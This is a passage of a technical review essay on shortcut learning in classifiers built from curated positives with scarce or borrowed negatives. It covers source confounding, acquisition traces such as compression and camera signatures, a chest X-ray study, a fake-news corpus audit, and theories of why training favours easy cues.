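# Shortcut learning in classifiers trained mainly on curated positive examples

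## What is a shortcut, and what changes when most examples are chosen positives?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. In the simplest case there are two categories, such as whether or not an X-ray shows pneumonia, or whether or not a molecule binds to a protein. The classifier learns its rule from examples labeled positive or negative, as a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the labels. The property that the builders want the classifier to detect is the target concept. The training procedure has only the examples and their labels, so it can produce any rule that matches them, even one that doesn't detect the target concept.

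Sometimes a classifier learns a different rule from the one its builders intended, and nobody notices until it is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this failure its usual name. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training set but fails when the target concept and a cue that accompanied it no longer occur together.

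The problem takes a particular form when people choose the positives carefully and give the negatives little thought. Datasets often come about this way because people keep better records of what is true than of what isn't. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed and usually leave out the ones the patient doesn't have.

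### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut clearly with a toy dataset. They drew 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. They placed each star at a random spot in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and each moon in the top left or bottom right. Then they trained a neural network with three layers of 1,024 units, each unit connected to the whole layer before it. Training lowers the network's training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong or uncertain outputs over the training examples. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

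The test set, made up of examples not used in training, contained 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons at random positions over the whole canvas. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network had learned the shapes' positions but nothing usable for telling stars from moons.

The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by members of the same team, points out that position and shape both solved the training problem, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, as people do. Position isn't an especially simple cue here. To predict the label, you need to know both whether a shape is on the left and whether it is near the top, because neither fact alone tells you anything about the label.

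A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and in this case averaged the results over all positions, scored 100% on both sets. It may have recognised the shapes, but it could also have solved the task by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Counting pixels works wherever the shapes are placed, but Geirhos and colleagues note that it would fail on a test with random sizes.

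The first network did very well on new images with the stars and moons in their usual quarters. Its shortcut was revealed only by a distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the classifier is later given. Most test sets come from a random split of the original collection, so they contain no such shift.

### Where the cue comes from

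Position in the toy example had a spurious correlation with the label, meaning a statistical link that holds in the dataset but not reliably in use. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two origins for such links. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a bird classifier can make mistakes by relying on the background. Other links come from how people collected the data. Steinmann and colleagues imagine a dataset in which some waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature and no landbird photographs do. The signature is an acquisition artefact, a trace of how an example was collected, as are the marks of a particular camera, hospital, file format or writing style.

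A correlation in the data only makes a shortcut possible. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label from those a trained model relies on. Many attributes may correlate with the label, but the model may rely on just a few of them.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and the proposed definitions give different answers even in easy cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the label during training that the core feature lacks, and carries no such information in deployment. By this definition, position isn't spurious in the stars and moons example, because shape already fixes the label completely and position adds nothing.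 Steinmann and colleagues use a wider definition, which includes any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task as the builders intend it, so it does cover position. The wider definition seems better for curated data, since a redundant cue can do as much damage as an informative one. However, it makes relevance depend on the builders' intention. If they wanted to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be irrelevant.

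### Four ways to train

Curated positives are examples of the target concept that people selected or took from a database of confirmed cases. Choosing them biases the sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labelled positives can be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The negative set shows the classifier what the target concept is not, and its makeup varies a great deal in practice. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, sort the field by what data the builders have besides positives. They put scarce real negatives and artificial negatives in one category, but splitting them helps because the two leave different patterns in the data. This gives four cases.

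Some training sets contain many positives and few negatives. A clinic, for example, might have records of a thousand patients with some disease and a few dozen records of healthy people who asked for an examination. Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, use a similar case to show that genuine negatives can still be unrepresentative, because healthy people who request an examination differ from healthy people at large. Published science also reports many more successes than failures, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that systems trained on it inherit this imbalance. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one experiment on predicting the outcomes of chemical reactions, in which researchers gave the training data the same surplus of successes as the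 literature. The correlation coefficient fell from 0.78 to 0.49, and the drop was larger with smaller training sets.

Some training sets combine chosen positives with borrowed or manufactured negatives. Someone who wants a phone to recognise their dog might take the positives from their own album and borrow the negatives from a stock picture library. Manufactured negatives come from a procedure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also describes a chemistry model that researchers tuned with 22 successful reactions and 748 synthetic failures.

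An advertising system knows which adverts a person clicked, and these are its positive examples. Some of the adverts the person didn't click would also have interested them, so Bekker and Davis argue for treating unclicked adverts as unlabelled instead of negative. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning.

Suppose a factory wants an alarm for a machine that has never broken down. Its only training examples are positives, in this case months of sensor readings from normal running. Khan and Madden point out that in this situation the factory can estimate how often the classifier will reject a normal reading, but not how often it will accept a faulty one, because it has no faults to test on.

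### The formula underneath

One identity ties these cases together. Write x for everything the classifier receives about an example. The odds of the positive label are its probability divided by the probability of the negative label, and the log odds are the logarithm of that, so that zero means an even chance. Bayes' theorem then gives:

log odds of the label given x = log [ p(x | positive) / p(x | negative) ] + log [ share of positives / share of negatives ]

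*Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) describes this as the quantity that logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, is meant to approximate. The first term on the right compares how common x is among the positives and among the negatives, so it depends on which examples the collectors gathered. The second term is the label balance, which is the same for every x and can be found by counting labels.

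In an invented dataset of 900 positive and 100 negative photographs, a date stamp appears in the corner of 60% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. For a classifier that uses only the stamp, the first term is log 12, or about 2.5, and the second is log 9, or about 2.2. Their sum is log 108, which matches the counts of 540 stamped positives and 5 stamped negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the second term would be zero, but the stamp would still multiply the odds by 12.

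The formula does not distinguish the stamp from legitimate evidence. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive a version that shows where the problem comes from. The log odds in a collected sample equal the log odds in the wider population plus the log of a ratio, which is the chance that x ends up in the sample if it is positive divided by the chance that it does if it is negative. When collectors treat both labels alike, the added term is zero. When they favour one label but ignore everything else, it is a constant. When the collection depends on other features, the term varies with x and becomes part of the correct answer for that dataset. Bekker and Davis remark that whether a sick person goes to a doctor depends on their socioeconomic status and the severity of their symptoms. Records of diagnosed patients therefore reflect both, and if the healthy comparison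 group came from somewhere else, both are evidence about the label.

So any difference in how the two sets came together is usable evidence to the learner. A model that picks up the date stamp has made no statistical mistake about its training data. This is why it doesn't help much to think of shortcuts as errors in the learning algorithm. (Manufactured negatives are a slightly odd case, as nobody sampled them from the world in the first place. The first formula still applies to them. It just compares real things with the output of a generator.)

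### What label balance can and cannot change

Taken at face value, the formula implies that label balance is harmless, because changing the proportion of positives shifts every example's log odds by the same amount without changing their order. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the matching result for logistic regression, where sampling by label changes the model's intercept but not its feature weights.

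But that holds only if the model can represent the true log odds, and real models often can't. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example about oatmeal and a rare disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of the disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with the family history and lowers it for everyone else. The model must give oatmeal a single weight for everybody, so that weight is a compromise between the two effects. The weight is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, which makes oatmeal look dangerous, but −0.83 when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal look protective.

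The sign flips because logistic regression gives the most weight to people whose probability of being sick is near one half. In the full population, only people with a family history have a high enough risk to affect the fit substantially. Adding more sick people to the sample raises everyone's apparent risk, so the large group without a family history begins to affect it substantially too.

Having mostly positives also affects training more directly. The training loss is a weighted sum of the average loss on positives and the average loss on negatives, and unless builders rebalance the data, each weight is that label's share of the examples. With 900 positives and 100 negatives, the average loss on positives gets nine times the weight, and a classifier that labels every training example positive is already 90% accurate on them.

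Even when the classes are balanced, a small negative set gives a poor estimate of how common a cue is among negatives. Suppose the date stamp occurs in 5% of negatives. In a sample of 20, there is about a 36% chance that none has it, which would make the stamp appear to guarantee a positive label.

### Measures that hide a shortcut, and one that finds it

A false positive is a negative example that the classifier labels positive. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) defines precision as the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how rare positives are. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives has a precision of 90% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but only about 8% in a population where one person in a hundred is positive.

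AUC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate, avoids this dependence. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, and *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) gives the usual reading of 0.5 as random guessing. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) stresses that AUC means the same thing whatever the class balance. But it does depend on which negatives are in the test set. If the dog detector has an AUC of 0.99 against stock photographs, that is very weak evidence of how it will handle the neighbour's dog. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) adds that no AUC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

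Worst-group accuracy tests for shortcuts directly. A group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious cue, such as boats on land, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. This measure is useful because, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) explains, models that rely on a shortcut "can be accurate on average" yet do no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. A classifier that used only position to tell stars from moons would get every star in a star quarter right and every star in a moon quarter wrong. Its average accuracy on the randomised test would be about 50%, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

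Computing that figure requires examples in every group. In the original training images, two of the four groups are empty because no star appears in a moon quarter and no moon appears in a star quarter. Collections of curated positives with few negatives often have empty groups too. If the dog owner's collection has no negative photographs from the owner's own phone, re-splitting the collection can't fill that group.

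## How do traces of data collection come to stand for the label?

A phone might learn to recognise its owner's dog from positive examples in the owner's album and negative examples in a stock picture library. Knowing which collection a photograph came from is then enough to know its label. This correlation between source and label in the training data is called source confounding. It makes a shortcut possible if the source also leaves a trace in the examples that a model can detect.

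Take an invented case. A team wants to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. It collects equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, but 90% of the sick ones come from hospital A and 90% of the healthy ones come from hospital B. The hospitals use different machines, and hospital A's images are slightly sharper. A model that learns nothing about lungs can tell the hospitals apart by sharpness and answer "pneumonia" for hospital A. If it gets the hospital right 95% of the time, it gets the diagnosis right 86% of the time:

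0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The second term covers images where misidentifying the hospital happens to produce the right diagnosis. A randomly held-out test set has the same proportions, so the model scores about 86% there too. If hospital A then starts using the model on all its patients, the model flags 95% of both sick and healthy patients, and its AUC is 0.5.

If every sick patient came from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, a model's accuracy at diagnosis would equal its accuracy at identifying the hospital. How well models can identify an example's source therefore matters, even though few people need a classifier for that.

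Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, writes the problem down for news articles. An article consists of content c, which bears on whether it is true, and a provenance signature s, the style and formatting that come from its publisher. With y for the label, source confounding means that

I(s; y) in the benchmark ≫ I(s; y) in use

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. More articles from the same publishers don't help, because they have the same link between s and y. Neither does a bigger model.

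### Naming the dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros tested whether a classifier could identify which image collection a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". They used 12 collections from object recognition research. Most of the collections' makers had wanted them to be as varied as possible, so the task should have been hard. Torralba and Efros trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates categories with flat boundaries, on 1,000 images from each collection. They tested it on 300 images from each collection's test set and repeated this 20 times. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

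Much of this could come from the collections' different aims, since some contained city streets, others countryside and others single objects. So Torralba and Efros cropped the cars from the images in five of the collections and ran the test on those alone. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between collections, with mostly side views in Caltech-101, many racing cars in ImageNet, and cars often partly blocked by small objects in LabelMe.

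Over the following decade, researchers built collections thousands of times larger, partly in the hope of making them less biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of these, taking a million training images from each: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of the web). A modern convolutional network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It classified each image separately, so it couldn't have been comparing statistics over a batch.

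They then tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 cases. The other four cases were the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl. Collections with a common origin were harder to tell apart, as you'd expect if the network was picking up traces of origin. But even the lowest accuracy was 62.8%, so two teams that filter the same archive differently still seem to leave different traces.

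The task doesn't need a powerful model. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the first combination, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 77.8%.

To test whether the networks had just memorised their training images, Liu and He divided one collection at random into several fake "datasets". The networks could only tell these apart by memorising, which quickly became intractable as the researchers added images. With the real collections, adding training images improved accuracy on new images, so the networks were detecting a real difference, though the experiment doesn't show what it was. People upload different things to Flickr than to Wikipedia, so much of the trace may be subject matter that a person could also learn to spot.

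### Recognising the camera

Other traces are invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, for other programs to use. They kept the encoders frozen, without further training, and trained only a linear classifier on the representations to predict how each picture was taken or processed.

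The photographs came from Flickr, along with the camera's record of its make and settings. No photographer appeared in both the training and test sets, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising someone's style. Because people photograph different subjects with different equipment, Ramos and colleagues also covered the central 95% of each image, leaving a thin border in which the subject was almost impossible to recognise.

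The classifier had to choose among nine manufacturers, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. With every encoder trained to match images to captions, the classifier was right more than 20% of the time, and with some, more than 30%. These accuracies are low, but they come from the edge of the picture. Processing left much clearer traces. When Ramos and colleagues compressed whole images at one of six strengths, a linear classifier using the best encoders identified the strength more than 80% of the time.

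In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues used the same benchmark in *Invisible Shortcuts* to investigate the source of this sensitivity. An ordinary ResNet50, a standard convolutional network trained to recognise the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, scored 23.8% on camera manufacturer, although nobody had trained it to recognise cameras. They attribute this to a correlation between equipment and subject in the training data. For example, they found that in a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

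When examples are scarce, people often train a small classifier on top of a pretrained encoder. The encoder's output already represents traces of the camera in a form that a linear classifier can use. If the positives come from one kind of camera and the negatives from another, the small classifier needs very little data to learn to tell them apart by camera.

### A trace that a model could use and a trace that it does use

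The evidence so far shows only that a trace can be decoded, meaning that a classifier can learn to predict an image's source from the image or from a network's representation of it. A classifier trained for another task may not use the trace, because a network can compute information that has little effect on its answer. Showing that it does use the trace requires changing the trace while keeping the rest of the example the same, or breaking the link between the trace and the label, and then checking whether the classifier's answers change.

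Torralba and Efros also trained car classifiers, each on one collection, and tested them on others. Average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision over all its possible thresholds, was 53.4% on the collection each classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others. This drop shows that the classifiers learned something narrow, but not that they used the source as a cue. In each training set, the cars and the negatives (the other images) came from the same collection, so knowing the collection didn't help predict the label. The drop has other causes, including different views of cars and differences in difficulty between collections. Torralba and Efros also suspected the negatives and tested them separately.

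Ramos and colleagues tested whether the type of camera affects which photographs an encoder matches. They took 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a pool of other pictures. When the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the partner, camera type could not favor them over it. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures instead came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder that had found the right partner almost every time could fall below 85%, which means it sometimes ranked a different scene from the same type of camera above the same scene from the other type.

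In a related experiment that bears directly on source confounding, the same team classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images and manipulated the compression. Accuracy was only slightly lower when compression varied at random than when it was the same throughout. But for the sensitive encoders, accuracy changed a lot when compression lined up with the label, for instance when images of the right category were compressed differently from the test image and all the wrong ones matched it.

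These experiments use encoders that were already trained. Stojnić and colleagues instead controlled the correlation between compression settings and labels during training. They assigned each object category in ImageNet one of 22 combinations of compression settings, then recompressed all the training images to make several versions of the data. In one version every image had its category's settings, in another the settings were random, and in the rest only some percentage of images had their category's settings. They trained a network on each version.

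As the link between compression and label got stronger, the networks did worse on the original test images and better on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training set. The two test sets contained the same pictures, so the networks must have been using the compression to name the object. The stronger link also made it easier to decode other things, including the camera's manufacturer, although the team had manipulated only the compression.

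Natural correlations are much weaker than the strongest of these. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between compression and category in the standard ImageNet training set using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found a value of 0.047. V would be 0.8 between hospital and diagnosis in the invented pneumonia data, and 1 in the dog owner's collection. Unlike a two-source collection, a broad collection with many categories dilutes the link between source and label. I would therefore worry more about a small set of curated positives with borrowed negatives than about ImageNet.

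How easily a trace can be decoded from a network also doesn't always match how much the network uses it. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which camera settings and subject had a weak, natural or strong link. The stronger the link, the more the camera settings interfered with finding the right picture, but the results for decoding those settings were less conclusive. When they tested their networks layer by layer, compression was easy to decode in the middle layers of the one trained on ordinary ImageNet and harder to decode in later layers. In the one trained with a strong link, it kept getting easier to decode up to the last layer. Later layers may therefore discard a trace found in the middle of a network.

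### Chest X-rays

Some of the early warnings came from medicine. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on chest X-rays from two institutions did not generalise well to a third. Source confounding could explain such a drop in performance, but so could differences between the patients. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues suspected that shortcuts were part of the cause. They tested separately whether networks could decode a potential shortcut from the images and whether they used it to make predictions.

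Researchers trained networks to predict facts about patients from their chest X-rays, using a group of 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The AUC for sex was at least 0.96 in all three. In the hospital group, it was 0.97 for whether the patient had a pacemaker and 0.91 for obesity. The networks also predicted whether a patient was on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. But a patient's age alone predicted that equally well, so the network may only have been estimating age from the bones rather than decoding insurance status itself.

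To test whether networks use such information, they built training sets with the most extreme skew possible. In one, every woman had the diagnosis and no man did, so two of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis were empty. They compared the resulting network with one trained on a similar number of patients among whom sex and diagnosis were unrelated. Sex and diagnosis were also unrelated among the test patients. The diagnosis was heart failure in the hospital group and pneumonia in the public collections.

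| Patients | AUC for sex | AUC for diagnosis, no skew in training | AUC for diagnosis, extreme skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the network trained on skewed data was barely better than chance at diagnosis. The pacemaker was an exception. Networks could detect it almost perfectly, but skewing the data towards it did not measurably worsen diagnosis. The classifier may not have used a trace that was available to it, but only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the error bars were wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop in performance.

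Jabbour and colleagues point out a weakness in this design. They had to leave patients out to create the skew, and that changes the training set in other ways. So they ran a second version with the same patients and changed only the processing. They blurred each X-ray with one of two filters, chosen to match the diagnosis. They made three pairs of filters, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73. Diagnosis got significantly worse with the two pairs that were easiest to tell apart. Only the blur differed, so the networks must have been using it. This version is also the closest to a real acquisition artefact, because hospitals process their images differently.

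These results describe one network design from 2020 under a skew that the researchers imposed. They show that a diagnostic network can take this kind of shortcut, but they don't measure how often current medical models do.

### A fake-news corpus that the subject field solves

Perfect links between a cue and the label also occur outside experiments, as in a corpus that researchers have widely used to train fake-news detectors. Its positives are 23,481 fake articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, and its negatives are 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters.

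Researchers routinely report accuracies around 99% on this corpus. In September 2026 Verma, an independent researcher, published an audit of what those scores measure. He mostly reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of positives that the classifier finds, where 1 is perfect.

Every article in the corpus has a subject field. Genuine articles have one of two values in it, and fake articles have one of six others. Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and its F1 was 1.000. This partial-input baseline shows that a classifier can get every label right without the article's text. It doesn't show what a classifier does when it receives only the text, because that classifier isn't given the field.

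The article text also contains traces of how the data was collected. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Many articles are duplicates, so under a naive random split 19% of the test articles appear word for word in the training set. After Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, the F1 of a simple linear classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

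A linear classifier adds up one weight for each word or pair of words, so its weights show directly which terms it uses. The terms weighted most strongly toward "real" included *said*, *factbox* and the names of weekdays, which are habits of agency reporting. Those weighted most strongly toward "fake" included *video*, *featured image* and *getty images*, which come from web publishing. These habits run all through the text. After Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926, so removing the giveaway words one at a time is unlikely to work.

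He then tried to break the link between style and label. When he trained on some subjects and tested on others, F1 for the best linear classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Most of that drop occurred because the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. With the original share restored, F1 was 0.9427. Average precision fell by about five points. The test was probably lenient, because the genuine articles on both sides of the split still came from Reuters, so agency style remained a good cue. Splitting the articles by date barely reduced performance, which makes sense because the publishers' habits hardly changed over the period.

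The hardest test used LIAR, a separate collection whose test set holds 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Classifiers trained on the whole news corpus had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on it, and all were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real". Some of this failure may be due to length, because the statements average 18 words and the articles over 400. Verma acknowledges that the test changes both the source and the type of text. Even so, a classifier that had learned much about truth would presumably have done better.

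A more capable model didn't help. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the same articles. It beat the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the new subjects, its average precision fell by 13 points, and its F1 was 0.26 because it labelled nearly everything fake. The usual validation procedure would have given no warning of this, since the model's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation articles, which Verma had set aside from the training subjects to choose between versions of the model. Verma attributes the failure to the corpus, where all of a publisher's articles have the same label, so a rule based on publisher fits the data as well as a rule based on truth.

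## Why does training favour the shortcut when the real concept is also there?

The link between publisher and label in Verma's news corpus made a shortcut possible, but it doesn't explain why training led to one. Networks often rely on such a cue even in datasets where the target concept predicts the label better, which is harder to explain.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain the preference for shortcuts with two properties of a feature, meaning anything in the input that a network could use. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, measured as the share of examples that the best rule using only that feature would get right. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. If only predictivity mattered, a network would rely on each feature as much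 as a statistically optimal classifier would. Availability covers whatever makes the network rely on a feature more than that.

To vary predictivity and scale separately, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example began as two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Both numbers tended to be above zero for positives and below zero for negatives, and the strength of that tendency set the feature's predictivity. The researchers then multiplied each number by a scale and by its own random direction in 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to form the input. A larger scale makes a feature a bigger part of the input but doesn't change how well it predicts the label.

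They trained networks on 3,200 such examples, half of them positive, and measured how much more closely each network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same figure for an optimal classifier. The result, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the network relied on the shortcut only as much as the optimal classifier did.

The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature had the larger scale. If the shortcut's scale was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

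The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours predicted the label and the size of each shape set its availability. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a collection of birds against land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

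Acquisition artefacts such as compression and scanner sharpness probably make good shortcuts partly because they affect the whole image, whereas a tumour or a bird may occupy a small part of it.

Availability also depends on the network. In the stars and moons experiment, position was highly available to the fully connected network but not to the convolutional one.

### How the easy feature starves the harder one

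Training tends to find simple rules first, which researchers call simplicity bias. The order matters because learning one feature weakens the training signal for the others, so the network often doesn't learn them all.

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. In an untrained network, that probability is about one half for every example.

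Suppose there are 1,000 photographs. The target concept settles every label, and the background agrees with the label in 950 of them. The network learns the background first, and with the background alone the best it can do is to be 95% confident. The 950 agreeing photographs now pull with a strength of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each:

950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95

At the start the total was 500, so the pull towards the target concept, which predicts the label correctly in every photograph, has fallen to 19% of its original strength. With ten exceptions it would fall to 4%. With none, it would fade towards zero as the network became more confident. The dog owner's collection has no exceptions, because every photograph from the owner's phone is positive.

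*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, while analysing how the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a more general account in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They began with two classes of points on a plane that a network could separate only with a curved boundary. Then they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal position, which left its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting didn't restore the curved boundary.

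Their main equation follows a list of numbers α, one for each training example:

dα/dt = η [ log(1 − α) − log α − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ ]

At the end of training, each α equals the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label for that example, so it measures how strongly the example still influences the weights. Here η is the learning rate, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. S holds the strength of each feature, and U holds the amount of each feature in each example. The logarithms keep α between 0 and 1. The last term reduces α, with the strongest effect on examples that contain a strong feature.

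The network's final response to feature j is

z_j = (1/λ) s_j² Σ_i u_ij α_i

where s_j is the feature's strength and u_ij is the amount of it in example i. When a strong feature drives down α for the examples that contain it, the sum for any weaker feature in those examples shrinks as well. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening it reduces the final response to the other. They prove that this happens for two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength, with the stronger starving the weaker.

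The proof assumes two labels, cross-entropy loss with weight decay, and a network so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Hermann and colleagues also object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem can't show which of the two gives a shortcut its advantage.

### A concept that needs two facts at once

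A network in that very wide regime barely changes its internal features during training, so analysing it leaves out much of what real networks do. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* drops this assumption for one task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is positive when the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the spurious cue, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction q of the examples.

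The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own, so the gradient towards the XOR rule is weak at the start, while the gradient towards the cue is stronger. Both features then grow exponentially at similar rates, but the cue starts out larger by a factor of about √d. Soon the network's answers depend on the cue alone. For most of the remaining training, the XOR feature hardly grows because the network already classifies the examples that agree with the cue with high confidence.

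According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the agreeing examples and zero on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data, up to logarithmic factors, to learn XOR if the cue weren't there. The proof requires fresh examples in every batch, small initial weights, and suitable ranges for the learning rate, width and batch size. The most restrictive condition is that q must shrink faster than 1/log d, so the exceptions must become vanishingly rare.

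When q stays fixed, the network may eventually learn the real rule. There is no full proof of this, but a simplified calculation for a single unit gives the rate at which the XOR feature grows once the cue has settled:

2q(1 − q) log[(1 − q)/q]

The factor 2q(1 − q) is the remaining pull per example from the photographs above, where it was 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The whole expression is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Cutting exceptions from 10% to 0.1% therefore slows the growth nearly thirtyfold. In simulations with 100-number inputs and a large enough share of exceptions, some units learned the XOR rule after a delay, while others kept the cue.

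### Shortcuts as the directions that training learns fastest

Training can also favour a cue simply because most of the data contain it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are output patterns that training fits independently of one another. Under squared-error loss, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue k shrinks as exp(−ηkt) over time t, where η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues first.

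Lim and colleagues consider a linear network trained on data that form round, bell-shaped clusters. Most examples lie in clusters where the spurious cue agrees with the label, such as waterbirds over water, and a few lie in clusters where it doesn't. If the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, patterns aligned with the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues and the network fits them faster. This result assumes an infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays fixed during training.

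Speed alone wouldn't make the shortcut permanent. But a further result shows that, under squared error, the bigger clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on cluster k's direction is

w_k = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1 that hold 45% and 5% of the data. If V is zero, both weights are 1, so the small cluster counts as much as the large one. If V is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. The network can fit tight clusters exactly, but when the examples are spread out it has to compromise, and the compromise favours the larger cluster. This result doesn't need a fixed kernel, though it does assume that the two labels are nearly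 separable.

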